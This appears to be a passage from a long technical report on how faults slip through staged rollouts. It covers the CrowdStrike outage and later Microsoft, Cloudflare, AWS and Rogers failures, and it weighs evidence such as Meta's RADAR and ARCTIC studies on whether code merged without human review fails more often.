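The interpreter also did not check that the requested position was within the list before reading. Such a bounds check could have rejected the request for a 21st value. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to handle faulty content, but ordinary error handling cannot catch this kind of invalid memory access in the kernel.

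### Staged code, unstaged rules

CrowdStrike did release the sensor's code in stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each new version went to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to customers in general. Customers could also keep some machines one or two versions behind.

CrowdStrike classed the rules as configuration data, not code, and sent them out several times a day without these stages. A customer that stayed two versions behind still received the July rules when everyone else did, and its machines could crash if they ran version 7.11 or later. In Google's outage of June 2025, policy data also skipped a staged rollout.

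The miscount had therefore passed through every stage of the February release undetected. CrowdStrike says it trusted the July rules because of a March stress test, the validator's checks and earlier successful deployments. None of these was evidence about field 21. The interpreter had never fetched a 21st value on any of the machines that ran the earlier rules, so n is zero and the rule of three puts no upper limit on how often a fetch would fail.

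### The damage

CrowdStrike released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them 78 minutes later, at 05:27. In that time, the rules crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The withdrawal protected machines that came online afterwards, but it did not repair the ones that had crashed. The sensor stores its rules on disk and starts early when Windows boots, so a crashed machine could load the bad rule again and crash before it downloaded the correction. Someone often had to go to each computer and repair it by hand. Microsoft observed that organisations with recent restore points (saved copies of a working system state) recovered more quickly, and that virtual and cloud machines were among the fastest to recover. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

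The best measurements of the effect on a single sector come from hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, regularly checked whether hospitals' internet-facing services responded, using a system they had built to watch for ransomware attacks. Of 2,232 US hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had disruptions immediately after the update. The researchers examined 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. About 58% of the outages they timed by scanning network addresses ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

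These figures cover services that stopped responding and do not measure harm to patients. Tully and colleagues could not confirm that staff had lost access in every case, and many of the services were either impossible to identify or, in their judgment, irrelevant to patients. Their data also came largely from hospitals that use one brand of records software, Epic.

Financial losses are harder to establish because many of the figures come from parties to lawsuits. Delta Air Lines says it cancelled 7,000 flights and that the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, though Gizmodo notes the airline saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike's own expenses from the incident, after expected insurance payments, were $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies*.

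### What a canary would have shown

The CrowdStrike outage was close to the best case for a canary. Healthy computers rarely crash just after receiving a new rule, so a few crashes would have been enough to reveal the fault, whereas the online shop needed about 23,500 requests per group to detect a doubled error rate. Even if only half the machines had crashed during the bake time, the chance of seeing no crashes in a canary of 20 machines would have been about one in a million (0.5²⁰).

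Suppose CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to a random 0.1% of the machines that crashed. About 8,500 would still have crashed, but the other 8.49 million would have kept working if the rollout had stopped there. Those 8,500 computers, perhaps including some in hospitals, would have needed repair. CrowdStrike could have avoided most or all of that damage by trying the rules on its own computers first, as it did with new sensor code.

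A staged rollout with no check between stages would have achieved little. Suppose the rules had gone to 0.1% of machines, then 1%, 10% and 100%, with a new stage every 15 minutes unless somebody intervened. They would have reached every machine after 45 minutes, but in the actual outage CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw them. The rollout has to wait at each stage for evidence that the machines are still working.

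That evidence can be hard to collect because a crashed machine may stop sending telemetry without reporting an error. If an automated judge compares only the machines that still report, the canary can look healthy even though some of its machines have crashed. Kayenta's default settings have a similar weakness because they ignore metrics without data.

Counting all connected sensors would not have revealed the loss of every machine in a 0.1% canary either. CrowdStrike says that the count typically varies by about 1% from week to week, which is ten times the size of the canary. CrowdStrike would have had to record which machines received the rules, then check how many of them were still in contact ten minutes later.

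Some machines stop reporting for harmless reasons, such as a closed laptop, so this check needs a control group too. The choice of machines also matters. At 04:09 UTC it was just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney. A canary group of American office computers might have been mostly switched off, so few would have received the rules in time to crash. David Weston, who oversees operating system security at Microsoft, told CRN that a rollout needs the right distribution of machines to avoid false assumptions about location and hardware.

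### Can threat updates wait?

Attackers change their methods quickly, and customers remain exposed until a new rule arrives. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the July update targeted malicious named pipes that the company had recently observed in common attack tools. The harm from delaying such a rule depends on how many attacks it would have stopped in the meantime.

Suppose CrowdStrike sends four updates a day, and delaying each one by an hour lets attackers into 100 more machines. The delays would then cause 146,000 additional break-ins a year. A break-in can do far more damage than a crash, so the delays might do more harm than the rare outage they prevent. If each delay lets attackers into only one more machine, the total is 1,460 a year, and waiting looks much more worthwhile. CrowdStrike's accounts of the outage include no estimate of how many break-ins a delay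 would allow.

The July rules could probably have waited an hour, since CrowdStrike described their immediate purpose as gathering telemetry on possible new attack techniques. The crash also happened so quickly that a staged rollout would have needed to pause for only minutes to reveal it. A vendor could put every rule through a brief crash check and wait longer only for problems that take time to show, such as a rise in false alarms. During a serious attack, it could shorten the later stages but keep the crash check.

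Microsoft, a competitor of CrowdStrike, stages its security updates. In *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's Safe Deployment Practices*, Weber (2024) wrote that Defender for Endpoint follows safe deployment practices when it delivers them. Microsoft had a commercial reason to publicise this less than a month after the outage, but by then CrowdStrike had also adopted staged rollouts for its rules.

### Would reading have caught the miscount?

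The miscount reached customers even though people built this system and tested it both by hand and automatically. CrowdStrike describes the tests in detail but doesn't mention any review of the code before the outage, so we don't know whether a reviewer overlooked the miscount or nobody looked for it.

Reading the July rules alone would not have helped, because the template's definition allowed a pattern in field 21. To find the miscount, someone would have had to compare the 21 fields in the definition with the 20 values that the code supplied. People easily miss such a mismatch, but a program can check for it every time. CrowdStrike developed an automatic check for this on the day of the outage.

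A reader had a better chance of noticing the missing bounds check. Anyone reading the interpreter could have asked what would happen if a rule requested a value beyond the end of the list, even without knowing that such a rule would ever exist. Adding the check would have made the miscount harmless. Automated tools can look for this kind of mistake too. Fuzz tests, for example, feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails, and CrowdStrike ran them on the template after the outage.

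CrowdStrike could also have caught the fault without anyone understanding it, by loading the new rules on a test computer running the real sensor. As The Stack points out, the company relied on the validator instead of testing how the updates behaved on actual machines. A team that ships unread code can run such a test just as easily. The test is also less likely than a validator to be built on the same mistaken assumption as the code, because it checks only whether the real sensor crashes.

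### What had changed by 2026

CrowdStrike changed every safeguard that had failed.

| Safeguard | Why the fault got through | Change after the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | No check compared the 21 fields with the 20 values | An automatic check, in use from 27 July 2024 |
| Automated tests | All 12 cases had a wildcard in field 21 | Tests with a specific pattern in every field |
| March stress test | The test rule matched any value | Tests of every new rule, not just the first for each template |
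| Content Validator | It relied on the definition's count of 21 | A check against the number of values the code supplies |
| Content Interpreter | It had no bounds check for these values | A bounds check, added on 25 July 2024 |
| Rollout | Everyone received the rules at once | A canary, then successive rings with bake time |

Customers can now choose where and when their machines receive new rules. A hospital can keep its monitoring systems out of the first ring, but those systems will then be protected against new attacks later. If too many customers wait, the machines in the early rings may no longer resemble the rest.

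Microsoft made staged rollout a condition of membership in the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for makers of security software. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that members must release updates gradually, use deployment rings and monitor the results. CrowdStrike says it meets all the new standards. Weston told CRN that dozens of vendors had met the requirements, while others were taking longer. These are the companies' own accounts, and a vendor that uses rings could still fail to notice when machines in the first ring stop reporting.

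Microsoft is also trying to limit the damage when a bad update gets through. In 2025 it announced a preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel, where their faults should do less harm to Windows. It also announced quick machine recovery, which can send repairs over the internet to computers that fail to start. Microsoft planned to turn this on by default for Windows 11 Home but let administrators enable it on the Pro and Enterprise editions. An organisation that doesn't enable it could still have to repair its machines by hand.

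Most of the lawsuits against CrowdStrike have failed. Courts dismissed the shareholders' claims, and in May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit brought by airline passengers.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, and the case is still under way. The airline alleges, among other things, that CrowdStrike released the update "without staged deployments", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated computer systems and on its refusing help they offered.

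In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue much of its case, including its gross negligence claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasises the claims the judge rejected and suggests that the contract may limit any damages. The judge noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike's technical account makes that plausible, but the judge was deciding only whether the case could proceed, not whether the allegation was true. In its report for the quarter ending in April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence.

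## Why do some faults pass every stage of a rollout?

CrowdStrike's miscount passed every stage of the sensor's rollout because no rule used the 21st field until July. Some faults take effect only after the health check has finished, and others reach production by a route that has no stages. Automated systems can work together for years before their timing happens to clash. A run of successful stages can also lead a company to relax its checks.

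Teams that ship unread code rely on the same safeguards as the companies in the outages below. These outages are not evidence against AI-written code, since the companies blamed ordinary defects and procedures. Microsoft insisted that AI had not caused its November 2026 outage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The cases also don't show how often staging fails, because companies rarely publish reports on faults that a canary stopped.

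### A bug that waits for rare conditions: Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, though its severity varied by region. Parts of Teams, SharePoint and Copilot also failed.

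The fault was in Microsoft's network gateway, the servers that carry connections to Exchange Online and many other services. In July Microsoft began installing a Windows fix made specially for them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the fix passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft (2026) explained in its final post-incident report of 20 November that the defect affected only a configuration used by Exchange Online and was absent from standard Windows.

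The fix made tasks compete for a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared piece of data. Under heavy load, the waiting tasks used up a server's processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines, whose many processor cores run more tasks at once, but Microsoft had run most of its load tests on machines with fewer cores.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a test can mislead. Suppose the lock is busy 45% of the time on a 16-core server. A 32-core server handles twice as many requests, so its lock is busy 90% of the time. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a request spends waiting for the lock and using it is

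time = time without waiting / (1 − busy share)

This is 1.8 times the minimum on the small server and 10 times on the large one. If traffic then rises by 16%, the small server's lock is busy 52% of the time and the delay grows only to 2.1 times the minimum. The large server would need its lock 104% of the time, so its queue grows until the server stops responding. A load test on the small server would show almost no sign of this problem.

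According to Microsoft's final report, the defect was triggered when planned maintenance had reduced the gateway's capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the gateway, and North American traffic was at its peak. In its preliminary report, Microsoft had attributed the lost capacity, nearly 14% of the total, to an unrelated fault. With 14 of every 100 servers missing, each remaining server carries about 16% more traffic, even before the Teams traffic is added. Microsoft considers this combination of conditions normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

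The preliminary report, which Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes in plain language, fills in the timing.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The Windows fix begins rolling out |
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Widespread failures begin |
| Within two hours | More than 80% of the gateway's servers stop responding |
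| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin installing a repair |
| 13 November, 14:17 | Webmail works normally worldwide |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The disruption ends |

The failure spread quickly because the system moved traffic from each failed server to working ones, which then had more work and failed in the same way. Rerouting traffic is sensible when one machine breaks, but here every server had the same defect. The barriers meant to confine the failure to one region also did not work. Teams chats and meetings mostly continued because Microsoft could move them to other infrastructure, but Exchange Online was too large to move.

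Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, who publicly explained the global Outlook outage, wrote that rollback, "flighting" (Microsoft's word for staged release) and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change several months old (quoted in Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). Engineers had to write a new update that returned only the affected code to its earlier state, and they began installing it 15 hours after the failures started.

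The waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it restarted. Engineers therefore took groups of servers out of service, repaired and restarted them, and returned them together, sometimes more than half a region at a time.

Most of the delayed email eventually arrived, but some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, and their senders received failure notices, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). The outage also delayed a security feature that removes malicious emails after delivery.

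A longer bake time would not realistically have caught this defect. Three months is already far longer than any normal canary, and catching the defect depended on that period including a busy hour when the gateway carried Teams traffic and servers were missing. Wider staging would not have helped either, because the fix was already running worldwide.

A better load test is the safeguard most likely to have caught this fault. Microsoft describes moving Teams traffic between gateways as routine, so it could have tested its largest servers with that extra traffic and some capacity removed. A team can also run such a test in production by sending one region's traffic to fewer servers at a quiet hour and keeping the rest ready to take it back. Someone reading the July fix might have questioned the lock, but to predict the failure they would also have needed to know how many cores the newest servers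 had and how much traffic Teams could add.

Microsoft has since made preventing such outages its most urgent engineering work. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) cites internal memos that set a goal of resolving global incidents within an hour, partly by using more AI agents for diagnosis. Meeting that goal would greatly reduce the damage from latent faults, even if Microsoft found no more of them in advance.

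### A crash after the health check: Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door receives web traffic at more than 210 sites worldwide and passes it to services run by Microsoft and its customers. It failed on 29 October 2025, disrupting Microsoft 365 from 15:45 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025).

In Azure Front Door, the control plane turns customers' settings into configuration data, and the data plane loads that data and handles the traffic. Microsoft traced the outage to a sequence of changes that two versions of the control plane had processed, producing data that the data plane could not handle safely. The failure happened some time after the data had loaded. The health checks had already run and passed by then, so a staged rollout carried the faulty data around the world.

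The online shop could make the same mistake with a new price list. Suppose its program crashes 12 minutes after loading the list, when it tries to clear the old list from memory. If the shop sends the new list to 1% of its servers at 12:00, 10% at 12:05 and all of them at 12:10, every check passes and every server has the list before the first one crashes at 12:12. With 30 minutes between stages, only 1% of the servers would crash.

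The faulty data also got into the backup. Azure Front Door keeps a "last known good" copy of its configuration to restore after a failure, and it saved the new data as that copy because the data had passed the checks. *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, an unofficial account by mohitmishra786, reports that engineers had to correct the copy by hand and then spend about four hours reloading data across the network. A team can guard against this by keeping several older copies and waiting much longer before labeling a new one good.

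Microsoft's explanation changed during the investigation. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* quotes a preliminary finding that a software defect let the change bypass the safety checks. In the later, more detailed account, the checks ran as intended but finished before the crash. The two explanations require different fixes, because preventing changes from bypassing the checks would not help if the checks end too early.

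A longer bake time could plausibly have caught this fault, if it had exceeded the delay before the crash. Adding more machines to each stage would not have helped, because they would all have passed the same early check. A test could also have caught the fault if it had combined data from both versions of the control plane and waited for the data plane to finish its background work. The fault came from a combination of two versions, so someone reading only the changed lines in one of them would probably have seen nothing wrong.

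Advania's *Azure Front Door* lists several repairs Microsoft planned, including checks for compatibility between versions, fuzz tests and a safeguard called "Food Taster", which tries every configuration change before it reaches production. Food Taster has to wait long enough for slow effects to appear. Microsoft also set a target of restoring any or all of its sites within about 10 minutes.

### A route without stages: Cloudflare, 18 November and 5 December 2025

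Cloudflare releases its software gradually, but in November 2025 it still sent some data and settings to its whole network at once. One example was a file listing the characteristics of a request that a machine-learning model should consider when recognising bots, which are automated visitors to websites. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and distributed it immediately so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

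On 18 November, engineers changed the access permissions on the database that supplied the file. A query that had returned each characteristic once now returned duplicates, because it did not specify which part of the database to read. The file normally listed about 60 characteristics, and the program that read it allowed no more than 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the program crashed instead of rejecting it. Many websites that use Cloudflare began returning errors at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and full recovery came at 17:06, according to Cloudflare's post-incident report.

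Cloudflare was making the permission change gradually, one group of database servers at a time, which made the cause harder to find. A query on an updated server produced a bad file and a query on any other server produced a good one, so for a while the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers at first suspected an attack. A canary comparison of the database servers would probably have shown nothing wrong, because the updated servers were working normally and the failure was in another system that used their output.

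An untested kill switch triggered the 5 December outage, and its setting also went out all at once instead of in stages. In response to the two outages, Cloudflare started its Code Orange programme, under which it set out to release configuration in stages with health checks, as it already did with software.

Staging would very likely have contained both outages, because the crashes came quickly and hit a large share of requests on the affected machines. A file that changes every five minutes is harder to stage, since there is little time to observe each version before the next one arrives. A company can update the file less often, or require each new version to run briefly on a few machines before it goes further. The second option would have been enough to contain the 18 November outage.

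Tests and readers also had a reasonable chance of catching the November fault. A test could have given the program a file with 201 entries. A reader could have asked what would happen if the file exceeded the limit, even without guessing why it might. Similarly, a reader of CrowdStrike's interpreter could have noticed the missing bounds check. Automated tools can also find some of the places where a program crashes instead of handling an error, without anyone reading the code.

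A fault can reach every user at once if the deployment system skips the stages of a rollout. In September 2020 Microsoft sent an update to the service that handles logins to its cloud products. The update should have started in a test ring with no customer data and then passed through five rings over several days. But according to a Microsoft report quoted in TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*, a latent defect made the deployment system misread its instructions and send the update to all the rings at once.

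People can bypass stages too. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before the larger Azure Front Door outage, Microsoft was cleaning up faulty configuration data. Its protection system blocked the data, but a manual override let it through to the next stage, where it triggered a latent fault that affected about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa. Bake time and better metrics don't help if somebody can overrule the result, so a team should limit who can do that and apply the limit to its AI agents too.

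### Automated systems that collide: AWS, 19–20 October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, began in a system that directs traffic to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. No new release triggered the outage. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. Amazon automates the directory entries because it constantly adds and removes servers.

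One program, the planner, regularly draws up a plan of which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the enactor, work independently to apply the plans, so that the work continues if one copy fails. Before an enactor starts, it checks that its plan is newer than the one in use. Late on 19 October, in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, the following happened:

1. One enactor checked its plan, started to apply it, and then became unusually slow.
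2. The planner produced several newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the newer plan with its own old one. Its check was by then out of date.
4. The second enactor began its routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that had just come into use.
5. The main entry now had no addresses, and the automation could not repair it.

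Programs could no longer find DynamoDB, although its servers were still running. Engineers corrected the entry by hand and restored the database in just under three hours. Other services took longer because they had a backlog of work. Customers could not reliably start new virtual machines until about 14 hours after the outage began.

Amazon called the defect a latent race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which separate processes finish. Such a defect can be very hard to detect in a canary. Suppose enactors apply a million plans a day, one in a million is slow enough to cause trouble, and the clean-up runs at the wrong moment in one in a thousand of those slow cases. An outage would occur about once every 1,000 days. A one-day canary handling 1% of the work would have a one in 100,000 chance of revealing the fault.

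A longer bake time or a wider rollout would therefore have helped little. A test that delayed one enactor while the others kept running would have been much more likely to expose the fault. Another option is model checking, in which a tool explores every possible order of steps in a simplified description of the system. Neither method requires anyone to read the program, but somebody has to describe what must never happen, such as deleting the plan in use.

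An expert reader might also have found the defect, because engineers who work on such systems know to ask what can change between when a program checks something and when it acts on the answer. But the reader would have had to consider the enactor and the clean-up together. Someone reviewing a change to only one of them could easily have concluded that it was safe.

Automation can also defeat the checks meant to control it. On 23 July 2026, an automated maintenance process removed important network routes in Microsoft's West US region, disrupting Azure and Microsoft 365 for several hours, according to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026). On its company blog, Messageware attributes the failure to a bug elsewhere in the automation that corrupted the information its safety check received. Messageware argues that such a check should compare an action with what the person asked for. Tests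 that repeat an agent's misreading of a request have the same weakness.

### Success that lowers caution: Rogers, July 2022

On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, lost mobile and internet service for about a day. Many could not call emergency services. The consultancy Xona Partners investigated the outage for the CRTC, the country's telecommunications regulator.

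Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases and had initially rated the work as high risk. After the first five phases went well, its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating of the sixth to low. In that phase, staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers, which direct traffic across the network. The routers received more information than they could handle and crashed within minutes.

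The seven phases were different changes, whereas the rings in a staged rollout receive the same change in turn, so five successful phases were very little evidence that removing a filter was safe. Five successes would have been weak evidence even if the phases had all been alike. If every failure rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the sixth phase would still have had a one-in-seven chance of failing, which few engineers would call a low risk for a national network.

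A team that works with AI agents could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose the shop's agents make 100 successful changes to page layouts and email wording, and the manager then lets them change the payment code without extra checks. That record comes from easier and less dangerous work. Baqar and colleagues' proposal to let an agent promote versions by itself after 100 deployments has the same weakness unless those deployments resemble the later ones. A safer rule would count successes separately for each kind of change and require more checks where a failure could do more damage.

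Longer pauses between the phases would not have prevented the Rogers outage, because the first five changes were sound and the sixth caused harm almost at once. Trying the change on a small part of the live network would also have been risky, since extra routing information from a few machines can spread to the rest. A laboratory copy of the network was the best place to discover the problem. Xona concluded that the low rating went against industry norms, which call for close scrutiny and laboratory tests before a change to this kind of filter. It also found that the core routers lacked overload protection that could have kept them running despite the mistake.

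A reader also had a better chance of catching this fault than any of the others. Even without knowing anything about the previous five phases, a network engineer who looked closely at the sixth change could have recognised that removing a routing filter was dangerous. The lower rating made Rogers less likely to examine the change that closely.

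## Does code that skips human reading fail more often in production?

To learn how often human reading prevents failures, we need to compare failure rates across many changes, some read by people and some not. An individual outage can only show what a reader might have noticed. The most direct figures come from Meta, where changes that skipped ordinary human review failed much less often than other changes, but Meta had selected them because they looked safe.

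### RADAR: merging without a reviewer at Meta

Meta automated some reviews because its engineers could not keep up. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth. The typical change also doubled in size, and fewer changes got a review within a day. Meta's system, RADAR, merges some changes without human review and sends the rest to people. A change has to get through four kinds of check:

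1. **Eligibility.** RADAR looks at where the change came from. If an agent wrote it from a saved set of instructions, those instructions must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and few reverts, meaning changes that developers later removed. Some code is off limits, including open-source code and code covered by financial-reporting law.
2. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model ranks changes by how likely they are to cause an incident. Agent instructions with a good record qualify if the change is among the safest 50%, while most other automated sources have to be in the safest 20%. For changes submitted by people, the default is the safest 5%.
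3. **AI review.** A language model reads the changed lines and looks for safe patterns, such as removing unused code, and for warning signs, such as logic errors. It approves a change only if it finds no warning signs and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
4. **Deterministic validation.** The change must also pass conventional automated checks, which always give the same answer for the same code.

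Some tools make mechanical edits, such as replacing an old function call with a new one everywhere. Their changes can skip the risk score and the AI review because engineers have approved the tool itself. Approved changes from automated sources wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them. Meta typically also puts changes through a canary and a staged rollout, so the incidents in the study are mostly ones those safeguards failed to prevent.

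RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues found that developers reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and that they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, but another Meta paper allows a rough estimate. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of changes that cause outages at about two in 1,000. At that rate, 331,720 ordinary changes would cause about 660 outages, compared with about 13 at one-fiftieth of the rate. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, because the first paper gives both rates per change reviewed, not per change merged. If all the failures came from merged changes, the incident rate per merged change would be about 1/31 of the usual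 rate, and the revert rate would be just over half the usual rate.

### How much of the gap comes from choosing safe changes?

Meta's risk score alone could explain much of the difference. According to Liu and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes cause more than 40% of outages. If 100,000 changes caused 200 outages, the riskiest 10,000 would cause at least 80, a rate of 0.8%, and the other 90,000 would cause at most 120, a rate of 0.13%. The riskiest changes would fail at least six times as often as the rest, even if reviewers treated both groups the same way.

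For the score to produce a fiftyfold gap in outages between the safer and riskier halves without any effect from human review, 98% of the outages would have to come from the riskier half. The published figures don't give this share. But RADAR is more selective than the score alone, because it also screens changes by source and content. Removing unused code or correcting a comment seldom causes an outage, even if nobody reads the change.

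The study is therefore good evidence that a company can identify many changes that are safe to merge without review. It provides little evidence about whether review would have made those changes even safer, and none about skipping review for riskier changes.

Meta also relaxed the risk limit during the study, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The newly eligible changes would be especially informative, because people had previously reviewed changes like them. But Adams and colleagues give only one pair of rates for all 535,000 changes, which could hide a higher failure rate in the new group.

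An awkwardly worded footnote in the paper appears to say that experts examined every RADAR incident and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This judgment carries some weight because hindsight usually makes mistakes look easier to spot than they were. But the number of incidents was probably small, and the paper does not explain how the experts reached their conclusion.

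RADAR's changes skipped human review, but some of their authors may have read them. Changes from automated sources are the most likely to be unread, and the paper doesn't report their failure rate separately, so its result can't be applied directly to unread code. Changes from Meta's maintenance agent, RACER, were probably a small part of the total, since it was merging about 3,000 a week at the time, while RADAR reviewed as many as 25,000 a day.

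### ARCTIC: authors who review their own changes

Meta has also tried letting developers review the code their agents write. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik et al., 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system that infers what the developer wanted from their conversation with the agent. It then summarises what the code does, scores the difference between the two, and highlights the parts that most need attention. If the results look good, the developer can confirm that the change is correct and merge it without first waiting for a colleague to review it.

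Meta attributed no defects to these self-reviewed changes, but developers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. These results don't contradict each other, since developers can revert a change as a precaution. However, the defect count excludes any defects that nobody traced to these changes.

The trial was voluntary and small, with 78 authors completing a self-review in one week in late spring 2026. We cannot tell how much either result means without knowing the number of changes. A revert rate of 0.33% could be a single revert among 300 changes, which could easily happen by chance even if the true rate were 0.17%. By the rule of three, Meta would need about 1,500 self-reviewed changes without an outage to show that such changes cause fewer than two outages per 1,000.

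Authors who used ARCTIC presumably read some of the code, but the highlighting was a poor guide to where the problems were. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real issue. It flagged 58% of them as needing a comment, but its top five findings included the right place in only about 10%. An author who read only the highlighted code would usually have missed the problem. The highlighter ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and models available in late 2026 may do much better.

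RADAR and ARCTIC both let developers merge without waiting for a colleague, but RADAR's changes had a third of the usual revert rate and ARCTIC's had twice the usual rate. The two systems handled different kinds of change, which could easily explain the difference.

### Company records before and after AI adoption

Other studies cover many companies but measure the use of AI coding tools, which is a poor proxy for unread code. A company can adopt these tools and still read all its code, and some review code more carefully after adopting them.

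The best-designed of these studies is a Harvard working paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that it covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the economists could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted to separate the effect of AI from general trends. After a firm adopted coding agents, its developers submitted 35.7% more changes, but approval took 56.1% longer and reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

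That is reassuring about AI-written code that people still review, but it is weak evidence about unread code, because reviewers may be the reason bugs did not increase. Woodruff adds that the paper has no data on production incidents, and that firms paying for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. The data came from Jellyfish, one such analytics company, which promoted an earlier version of the study by saying that code quality did not seem to suffer.

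Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports much more alarming results. Faros, which sells a platform for analysing engineering data, used two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. It compared the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. Incidents per merged change rose by 242.7%, and the number of changes merged without any review, by a person or an AI, rose by 31.3%.

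These are correlations. AI use generally grew over the two years, so anything else that changed during that time, such as layoffs or a move to new systems, could have contributed. Faros also published only the statistically significant results, which leaves out measures that barely moved. The average code change also grew by 51.3%, giving each one more room for mistakes. Faros says it hasn't yet tested how much of the deterioration comes from larger changes.

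The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per change rose by 242.7%, which together imply that the number of changes fell by about half. Yet Faros reports that merges per developer rose by 16.2%. The averages probably come from different sets of teams, so the 242.7% can't be read as the increase in risk for a typical change.

If the rise in merges without review is a count, as the wording suggests, part of it reflects more merges overall, and the share without review rose by only about 13% (1.313/1.162). Faros doesn't report how many of those merges led to an incident, which is needed to compare them with reviewed merges.

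Later data from the same company weakens the link further. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), which covers a more recent 12 months, reports that merges without review rose 76.3%, but incidents per change rose only 14.5%. If skipping review were the main cause of incidents, we would expect the two to rise at similar rates. Better models may have offset the loss of review, or teams may have skipped review mainly for safe changes, as Meta did. Total monthly incidents still rose 125.4%, because teams made many more changes, with slightly more incidents per change.

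It isn't clear that review is becoming rarer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. But in 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if not.

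### What DORA and the vendor surveys measure

DORA, Google's long-running research programme on software delivery, relies mainly on what people say about their own teams. Its 2025 report combined nearly 5,000 survey responses with more than 100 hours of qualitative data (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). Respondents who used AI more tended to report faster delivery but also more instability (summarised in Sev, 2026, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*). Instability covers failed changes and the unplanned work they cause. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the 2025 results were relative measures and that the improvements were not huge.

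DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering practices help. DORA argues that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, while Faros found the same deterioration in well-run organisations as in others and argues that surveys detect such problems late. Both have commercial interests, since Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools and Faros sells the kind of measurement it says surveys can't replace.

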